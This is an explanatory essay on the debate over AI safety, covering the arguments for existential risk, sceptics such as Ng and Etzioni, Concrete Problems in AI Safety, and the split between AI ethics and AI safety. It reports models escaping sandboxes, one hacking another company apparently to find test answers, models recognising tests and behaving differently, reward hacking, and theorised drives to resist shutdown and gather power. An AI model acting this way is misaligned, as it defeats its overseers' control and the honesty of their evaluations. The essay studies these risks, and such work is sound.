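# The Debate over Whether AI Safety Matters, and Where Commentators Stand

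## What AI safety is and what the dispute is about

AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, especially if it is unintended or catastrophic. People in the field test new models for dangerous abilities before release, try to work out how models arrive at their answers, and propose how governments should oversee the companies that build them. The field began on the fringe of computer science and now has government institutes, conferences and funders. It also has many critics. Some say the danger is imaginary, some say the field is unscientific or a distraction, and others say its advocates mainly want to hold AI back.

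The debate is heated because AI has become very capable in a short time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Harmful uses have grown as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new models have raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that investment in making AI more capable still outpaces work on making it safe.

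### Four terms

Researchers do not agree on what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), compares three conceptions. The broadest includes any project that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A narrower one covers only catastrophes that future systems might cause. The third, an engineering conception, treats AI safety as a branch of the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems, and would exclude philosophical arguments and most proposals for laws. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broadest, partly because the boundary of a field affects which work gets priority and whom politicians consult as experts. Ordinary usage falls somewhere between the broad and catastrophic conceptions.

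AI safety problems don't have to be catastrophic. If a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and call such events accidents. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

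Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so nobody watching could have told which the agent had learned. AI safety also covers harm from systems that do what their users intend, such as a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network.

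AI ethics deals with harms that current AI systems do to people, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. A typical case is a company training an image generator on artists' pictures without their consent. The broadest definition of AI safety includes these harms, but the two fields have developed as separate communities, and the boundary between them is still shifting. In their report, Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. By contrast, the agenda Casper and Mindermann published five months later includes sexual deepfakes and the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users alongside biological weapons and loss of human control.

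Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would count. So would a future in which people survived but permanently lost all power to AI systems. A cyberattack that left a continent without electricity for a month would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if people could rebuild. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction: accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, and AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests, which is the more prominent route in the literature.

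### The argument for concern

Safety advocates, meaning people who hold that AI poses a catastrophic risk and that more should be done about it, disagree about a good deal. Most of them would accept an argument with these premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably specify what a system will aim at, or check what it has come to aim at.
3. A capable system with the wrong aims could do great harm.
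4. Preparation takes time.

The conclusion is that work on prevention has to start before anyone can prove that it is necessary.

The growth in capability is the easiest premise to document. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can carry out by itself has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than a threefold increase each year. Their evidence stops in December 2025, when they judged that agents still could not operate alone for as long as a serious loss of control would require. That judgement already looks out of date. The past trend does not show how far the growth will go.

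Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and any reward is a stand-in for what the developer actually wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Checking a model's behaviour has also become harder, because leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and can respond differently when they do. A clean test result before release therefore gives less assurance about how the model will behave afterwards.

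The argument does not depend on a claim about machine minds, though the word "aim" may suggest one. *Loss of control*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that urges people to take up careers in reducing AI risk, treats a system as having a goal if it behaves as though it had one, that is, if it represents an outcome, plans how to reach it and adapts to obstacles. In this minimal sense, a self-driving car has its destination as a goal.

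The case for AI safety depends mainly on the claim that an AI system with the wrong aims could do great harm. Carlsmith (2021) gives the fullest version of this claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off would help a system achieve almost any long-term objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to gain them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

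Carlsmith breaks the danger into six steps, all to happen by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive anyway.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
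- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product was about 5% in 2021, and Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some of the spread in these numbers comes from the multiplication. Someone who gives each of six steps a 60% chance gets a total just under 5%, while someone who gives each step 80% gets about 26%, more than five times as high, even though both think every step is more likely than not.

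80,000 Hours describe two episodes that provide some direct evidence. Anthropic's testers told a model called Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, and email a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox without being told to and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. Both episodes support the premise about aims and show that current systems can get past real barriers, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting drive for power. 80,000 Hours acknowledge this and cite a May 2026 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a system trying to undermine human control or gain long-term power. They reply that such evidence might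 not appear early and might be hard to detect later. That could be right, but sceptics can fairly object that it makes the claim difficult to refute. Bengio and colleagues found experts divided. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may introduce useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence. The dilemma is a fairly good argument for research, which costs little compared with the systems themselves. It is much less obviously an argument for stopping anything, and this is where the debate over AI safety usually becomes confused.

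### Four questions that get mixed up

Somebody who says that they are "for" or "against" AI safety may be answering any of these:

- Is the danger serious?
- Can research reduce it?
- Do the people doing the research form a sound field?
- Should governments or companies slow AI down?

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. How serious the danger is depends on forecasts and on how AI systems behave. Whether research can reduce it depends on whether particular methods work and whether companies use them. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they ask for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better techniques. The soundness of the field depends on its standards, funding and openness to criticism. A field can study a real problem and still be in poor shape, as medicine was in 1750. Whether to slow AI is a political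 and economic question, and the answer depends heavily on how rival companies and countries act and on the value of what would be delayed. It also depends on what slowing means. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until conditions are met. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

Ruth and Walter are two invented speakers in this debate. Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and would like governments to spend ten times as much on safety research. But she opposes a pause, because she thinks researchers learn most from experiments on the strongest models and expects careless companies to take the lead if the careful ones stopped. Walter regards talk of extinction as science fiction. He would still slow AI immediately, because he worries about office jobs, electricity bills and the artists whose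 work the companies took.

Ruth and Walter would both be hard to place in a report that divided people into only two camps. Ruth agrees with safety advocates about the danger but votes with people who want AI built as fast as possible. Walter thinks the advocates are fantasists but might well march with them. Both positions are consistent, and so are others. For example, a person who thinks the danger is serious and that research cannot reduce it has the strongest reason to want AI stopped.

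People therefore often treat a good answer to one question as if it answered another. If a critic showed that safety advocates mostly wanted delay, that would be useful to know about the advocates, but it would not change how dangerous AI is. Likewise, convincing evidence that AI is dangerous would not show that a pause would help.

### Who the commentators are

Most people encounter this dispute through commentators, meaning the columnists, bloggers, podcasters, academics and executives who write or speak for the public. These commentators fall into more than two camps. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The picture above the guide shows six people: Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI; David Sacks, the White House's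 AI and crypto czar, who helps set government policy on AI; the political broadcaster Steve Bannon; and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li.

Commentators' views are not a sample of expert opinion, even when the commentators are experts. A pollster samples a defined group, such as researchers who published at certain conferences, in a way that does not favour people with strong opinions. Commentators volunteer their views, and editors and audiences often choose those who sound confident and take a clear position. A researcher who tentatively puts the risk at 2% seldom writes a column about it. One blogger can publish a hundred posts in a year in which a thousand researchers publish none. Some commentators also have financial incentives, since executives have products to sell and safety organisations raise funds by describing the danger.

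Some of the same caution applies to documents that experts sign together. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to Casper and Mindermann's agenda, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, so it is a good guide to what safety researchers think they should work on. But its contributors had come to a meeting about AI safety, so their agreement that the subject deserves more money is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

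## Up to 2017: how a fringe worry became a research field

The worry that machines might escape human control is as old as the computer. The computing pioneer Alan Turing thought that a machine able to think would soon outstrip its makers, and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In the 1960s I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, described how this might happen. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Very few people worked on the problem over the next forty years.

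Those who took it up in the 2000s mostly worked outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote hundreds of blog posts about reasoning and AI. The rationalist community, a group centred on the forum LessWrong, grew up around those posts. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a shared blog how fast Good's explosion would go. Yudkowsky expected that a single project could very quickly go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful, because its AI would keep getting better at improving itself. Hanson expected many small advances from many teams that copied and traded with one another, so that no one machine could outpace the rest of the economy. People now call the first scenario a hard takeoff and the second a soft takeoff. In a soft takeoff, engineers can fix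 the faults of one generation of AI before they build the next.

The AI profession was unimpressed by such ideas. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened a panel on them in 2008 and 2009. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel's finding of "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, became interested in AI risk in about 2007. In his post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he recalls that most people told him to come back when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it.

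### *Superintelligence* and its two theses

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the worry in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book became a bestseller, and most later debate about existential risk starts from two of its claims.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends to pursue. A chess program can improve until it beats every human player without ever considering whether chess is worth playing. Similarly, a machine could be more intelligent than any person and have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality very well, but only as a set of facts useful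 for predicting people, and it would have no reason of its own to act morally.

The orthogonality thesis answers people who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind as a matter of course. Philosophers who think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must feel some motivation to act on it will not accept this answer. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. One objection in Yampolskiy's catalogue is that nobody draws an AI at random from all possible minds. Developers choose what a system learns from and what they reward. So the thesis removes one reason not to worry, but it does not show that bad goals are likely.

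Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose one machine is built to make paperclips, another to cure cancer and a third to prove theorems. None will achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal to pursue instead. All three would do better with more money, more computing power and a better design. Each therefore has a reason to protect itself, guard its goal and gather resources, even though nobody programmed it to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument a few years earlier, and Carlsmith's six-step case rests on it.

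On this view, a machine would harm humanity because humanity was in the way of something else, not out of malice. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a short article by two safety advocates, argues that nobody expects a machine to wake up and decide to destroy humanity. The argument is strongest for a system that plans over long periods towards an open-ended goal. A program that answers one question and stops has little to gain from staying switched on, so how far the argument applies depends largely on how closely real systems come to resemble the long-term planner, which nobody could say in 2014.

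### The open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, invited leading AI researchers to San Juan, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. On 11 January the institute released an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the number of signatories at that point as just over 70. More than 11,000 people have signed since.

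Who signed the letter matters more than how many people did. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel six years earlier.

They signed a mild document. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for work to meet the requirement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. The attached agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), drafted by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, starts with unemployment, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its example of a badly specified goal is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up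 as much dirt as possible, which empties its bag on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Only the last part discusses machines that surpass people, and its argument is like the one for home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense even if the chance of a fire is small, as long as it is more than negligible.

LeCun and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, were well-known sceptics and both signed the letter, so a signature did not necessarily mean that the signatory thought AI might kill everyone. The letter does show that by 2015 a computer scientist could call safety research worthwhile without embarrassment.

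Researchers could also now get paid for this work. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, gave the institute $10 million. In July 2015, the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). That was more than three times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which were about $1 million each at the time, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

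### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal. Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, told an interviewer that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People have often mocked the line, but he had reasons, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives at length.

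Ng saw no path from the software of the day to human-level AI. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This suggested to Ng that humans learn quite differently, and that AI would need ideas nobody yet had. He thought evil machines might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on them productively. Meanwhile, AI was going to take people's jobs. When Ng repeated the comparison in 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him as having no objection to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. Stanford GSB (2017) later reported his complaint that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs.

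LeCun strengthened the case by warning about hype, which he said had killed AI four times in five decades, because funders cut budgets when machines fail to live up to it. Readers of Alexander's blog supplied what may be the best version of Ng's point, which is that work done before anyone knows what the technology looks like tends to be wasted. If Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping the punch cards in a locked box, where German spies couldn't read them.

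"Hundreds of years" now looks far too long, in a year when, as Williams reports, a mathematician working with an AI model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison also assumes that dangerous AI would give plenty of warning, which the other side denies. Overpopulation on Mars would build up over generations, any census would reveal it, and the settlers would have time to respond. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether dangerous AI would give that much notice. Ng also spoke as if the danger required machines to become conscious or evil, but Bostrom's argument requires neither.

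Ng's shortest objection, that he could see no fruitful open problem to work on, is harder to answer because the field had to produce such problems first. In the LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter noticed that Ng had also argued against Hollywood killer robots and early dates for advanced AI, but that the usual replies did not address this objection.

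### Scott Alexander's two essays

Alexander's first essay, in May 2015, attacked several journalists' claim that only outsiders such as Musk and Stephen Hawking worried about AI, while the people who built it knew better. He listed ten highly respected living researchers who shared the worry, plus Turing and Good. The ten included Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on learning from rewards; and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. Legg had made a much better forecast than Ng, predicting a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

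The list refutes the claim that no real expert worried, but it doesn't show how many did, because Alexander was looking for names on one side. He also included anyone who had made a strong statement about either extreme risk or a coming "singularity" (sudden, runaway growth in machine intelligence), although these are different beliefs. For example, Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected machines to succeed us and welcomed them as our heirs.

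The essay's more interesting claim is that the two sides hardly disagreed. Both the sceptics and the people they criticised thought that a few bright people should look into the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. Alexander quoted LeCun saying that even an unlikely and distant risk called for precautions, and Horvitz saying that a small chance justified some effort. I think Alexander was right about 2015, but the agreement depended on how little anyone was asking for. A few salaries cost the AI industry nothing. Later requests for regulation or a pause would cost it a great deal, and nobody could tell from the agreement on salaries how LeCun would respond to them.

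Later that month, in *No Time Like the Present*, also on Slate Star Codex, Alexander made the case for starting early. His short version has five steps:

1. Humanity will eventually build human-level AI, unless it destroys itself first.
2. Progress will continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that our survival depends on its goals matching ours.
4. Useful research on this is possible now.
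5. Since it is possible, we should start rather than wait for a clear need.

Alexander was more than 95% confident of each of the first three steps and about 50% confident of each of the last two. Multiplying these probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his own steps, gives a little over 20% for the whole chain. That is high enough to justify funding some philosophers and mathematicians, though it would be a poor reason to shut down an industry. Alexander noted that the public had just paid the boxer Floyd Mayweather ten times as much for one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

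Most readers accepted the first three steps but doubted the fourth, as Ng did. Alexander replied with three examples of problems people could already study. The first was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and forget everything else, and a machine that learns from rewards might likewise seize control of its reward signal instead of doing its job. The second was Pascal's wager, in which a machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs will obey anyone who makes a large enough threat, however implausible. The third was the evil genie problem, in which a machine does what you say instead of what you mean.

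Of the three problems, only wireheading, broadly meaning cheating the reward, has become a daily concern for people who build AI. Pascal's wager has so far mattered little to them. The genie problem has changed because language models proved good at understanding what people mean. Alexander had allowed for this, writing that the difficulty would be getting a machine to act on our meaning once it understood. Still, only one of the three has clearly held up, which suggests that the readers who made the punch-card comparison had a point.

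He also needed to explain why our better-informed descendants could not handle it. His reasons have fared differently.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the possibility that an AI behaves well only while people can stop it. Testing would then reassure everybody until it was too late. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise tests, which makes this reason look stronger than it did in 2015. But Alexander also expected weak systems to give no warning, and wrote that an AI as clever as a dog would never learn to hack its own reward. He was wrong about that, and his own essay contained the counterexample. He remembered hearing of a program that bred and mutated pieces of code until one of them broke into the scoring function and gave itself an absurdly high score. Because cheating appears early, researchers can study it in systems that are not yet dangerous.

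Alexander's next reason was a hard takeoff. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or months, nobody could test the human-level version properly. He pointed out that evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, which is too short for a redesign, so perhaps intelligence is mainly a matter of scale. Scaling has since driven much of AI's progress, but so far it has taken years and produced many usable systems along the way, which fits Hanson's picture better. The last stage, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, could still go faster. The speed of takeoff also matters for policy. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written when OpenAI launched with a promise to share its work, Alexander argued that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, and is reckless otherwise.

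The dullest reason for starting early, that hard problems take longer than people expect, has held up best. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to launch the field of AI gave themselves two months to teach computers human language. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, the median date for human-level AI had been 2040, which left 25 years for questions that philosophers had failed to settle in centuries. This argument doesn't depend on a treacherous turn or an intelligence explosion, but it does assume that some early work would be useful, so it doesn't answer Ng's objection either.

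### The quarrel in *MIT Technology Review*

In September 2016 Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had polled the AAAI's fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey* by AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, the AAAI sent 193 fellows one anonymous question in March 2016. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

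| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni put the last two rows together, called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that the experts saw no threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, who had spent years warning about the danger, was one of the 54 fellows in the third row of Etzioni's table. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. They added that he could have drawn a different headline from the same table, that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough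 being near, and he thought the experts' dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll did not support Etzioni's conclusion. Suppose that a superintelligent machine will arrive in 40 years and that learning to make one safe takes 40 years. Then the work has to start today, yet a person who believes all this will truthfully tick "more than 25 years". So will somebody who expects a harmless machine in 40 years, and somebody who expects the machine in 500. To get from the dates to "no threat", Etzioni also had to assume either that the machine would be safe or that people could leave the safety work until later, and the poll contains no evidence for either. Dafoe and Russell compared his reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away.

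The timing of superintelligence does matter. If it were centuries away, the money would probably be better spent on other things, and Etzioni could have argued that. His poll would have given that argument some support, but not much, because people who expected superintelligence in 26 years and people who expected it in 500 would have chosen the same answer.

Dafoe and Russell also cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That question was at least about danger, but people who take the idea seriously may be more likely to answer such a survey, as Alexander had warned when he used its dates. Much larger surveys have since asked researchers about the danger directly.

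Etzioni replied graciously, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still held that claims about risk need data. In a later article, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises, he listed signs that would show advanced AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at small versions of the Turing test, which language models have since passed.

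### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

By then the field had a much better answer to Ng. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the paper with the box and the vase. One of them was Dario Amodei, whose concern about safety therefore predates Anthropic by several years. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans an office, and asked what could go wrong with it in five different ways:

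- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its camera. Rewarded for using cleaning supplies, it pours bleach down the drain.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every item during training.
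- **Safe exploration.** The robot ought to try out mopping strategies, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** A robot that learned its trade in a factory uses harsh chemicals in the office, or washes the office pet with soap.

The first two faults occur because the designer specified the wrong goal. In the oversight case, the goal may be right, but checking often whether the robot is meeting it is too expensive. The last two can happen even with a correct goal, because of how and where the robot learns.

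The paper's section on side effects shows how this differed from earlier work. The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing the room, say in proportion to *d(s, s₀)*, the distance between the room's present state *s* and its initial state *s₀*. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. If the robot were instead penalised for having the power to cause damage, it might smash the vase so that it could no longer do so later. None of these remedies works as it stands, but a graduate student could try to improve on any of them in a small simulated room. The paper suggests experiments of that kind throughout.

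I think this is what made the subject respectable. Amodei and colleagues wrote in the ordinary language of machine learning and worked at laboratories that other researchers wanted to join. They credited MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with earlier work on some of the same problems, but described MIRI's approach as more philosophical and their own as empirical. A reader could reject Bostrom's arguments and still want a robot that didn't break things. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called their paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its list of problems and its robot example to explain safety.

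### What became of the five problems

Researchers soon turned the list into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of tiny simulated worlds. In one, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent gets its reward only for reaching the goal. The experimenters measure the side effect by comparing that reward with a separate score, hidden from the agent, which deducts 5 points if the box is left against a wall and 10 if it is left in a corner, where nobody can get it out again.

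None of the five problems has been solved, and research on them has gone very differently. Researchers made some progress on side effects in toy worlds. One method treats the stated reward as a clue to what the designer wanted, so the agent becomes cautious in situations the designer may not have thought of. This work has not scaled up to a general solution, and a coding assistant that deletes a user's files while tidying a project has the same fault as the robot.

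Reward hacking has grown from a curiosity into a routine problem. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, apparently to find the answers to their test, they did what the robot does when it switches off its camera, but with much more skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses planted deliberately to expose any agent that exploits them. It also warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trap and avoid it.

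Scalable oversight had the largest effect on the industry. In 2017 a group that included Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, so that the systems could learn from a small amount of human judgement. Later versions of that method helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. A safety technique thus made AI more useful and profitable, which some safety advocates have regretted. The technique is limited because people reward persuasive answers whether or not they are correct, and this problem matters more as models improve.

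Safe exploration became less urgent when language models took over, because they learn mostly from text, where a mistake during training can't physically hurt anyone. It is becoming more urgent again now that companies train agents to use real software. On distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes the risk that a cleaning robot won't notice it has moved from a factory to an office. Developers today also have to worry about the less expected problem of models that recognize when they are no longer being tested.

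## 2018–2023: the AI ethics critics, the pause letter and the extinction statement

While AI safety researchers were studying hypothetical cleaning robots, other researchers were finding faults in AI systems that companies already sold. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 35% of darker-skinned women. Work like this became the core of AI ethics. AI ethics researchers came mostly from the study of bias and fairness and from the social sciences, while many AI safety researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

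The AI ethics and AI safety communities both wanted AI to benefit people. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that a few months later Aaronson reported that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python.

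### What each side said about the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas collected the complaints on both sides in *Views on AI aren’t binary* (2023), first titled "Don't slip into binary thinking about AI". The subject was so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who commented on drafts.

Many AI ethics researchers thought that AI was nowhere near escaping human control. They said that safety advocates believed the industry's hype and put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. They also objected that the advocates were mostly well-off white men from a few elite universities. They argued that such people worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would affect them as well as the poor. They also said that safety advocates were drawing money, students and politicians' attention away from other work on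 AI. Some critics had suffered professionally for their own warnings. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced AI safety to a group of movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that our actions matter largely through their effects on the far future, when most people who will ever live may be alive. Torres argues that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up share these roots, so the first group will join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, used to find this absurd and now sees some support for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google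 DeepMind and Anthropic all endorse safety while racing to build stronger systems. But a movement's history is evidence only about its members, and a person with terrible reasons for worrying about AI may still be right that it is dangerous.

Safety advocates complained that critics dismissed the danger without showing what was wrong with the argument. Critics called language models "spicy autocorrect" and compared AI safety to a religion. People who expected a catastrophe thought it was futile to work only on present harms.

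Häggström set out to describe two equally hostile camps but changed his mind. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. Apart from the odd snide remark, the closest he found to such a call from a leading safety figure was Geoffrey Hinton's statement that AI replacing humans as the apex intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, Hinton also said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but according to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left that half out when they quoted him.

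The imbalance may come from what each side believes rather than from one side being ruder by nature. People who think AI will never escape control have a reason to want the talk of extinction to stop, because they see it as a waste of time, while people who expect extinction have no reason to deny that face recognition is biased.

The disagreement was also about values. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety with protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics with helping those who are worst off. Two trustees of a foundation could agree on all the facts and still vote differently on whether to fund research that slightly reduces the risk of extinction or an audit of software that wrongly denies benefits to poor families.

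The two camps also agreed about more than they admitted. Both thought technology companies neglected their responsibilities, that competition made this worse, and that governments should step in. Both worried that design mistakes made now would be hard to undo. Many people belong to neither camp, including open-source developers, security professionals and most people outside the West. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to connect the two camps' concerns by suggesting ways existing AI could raise the risk of human extinction from other causes.

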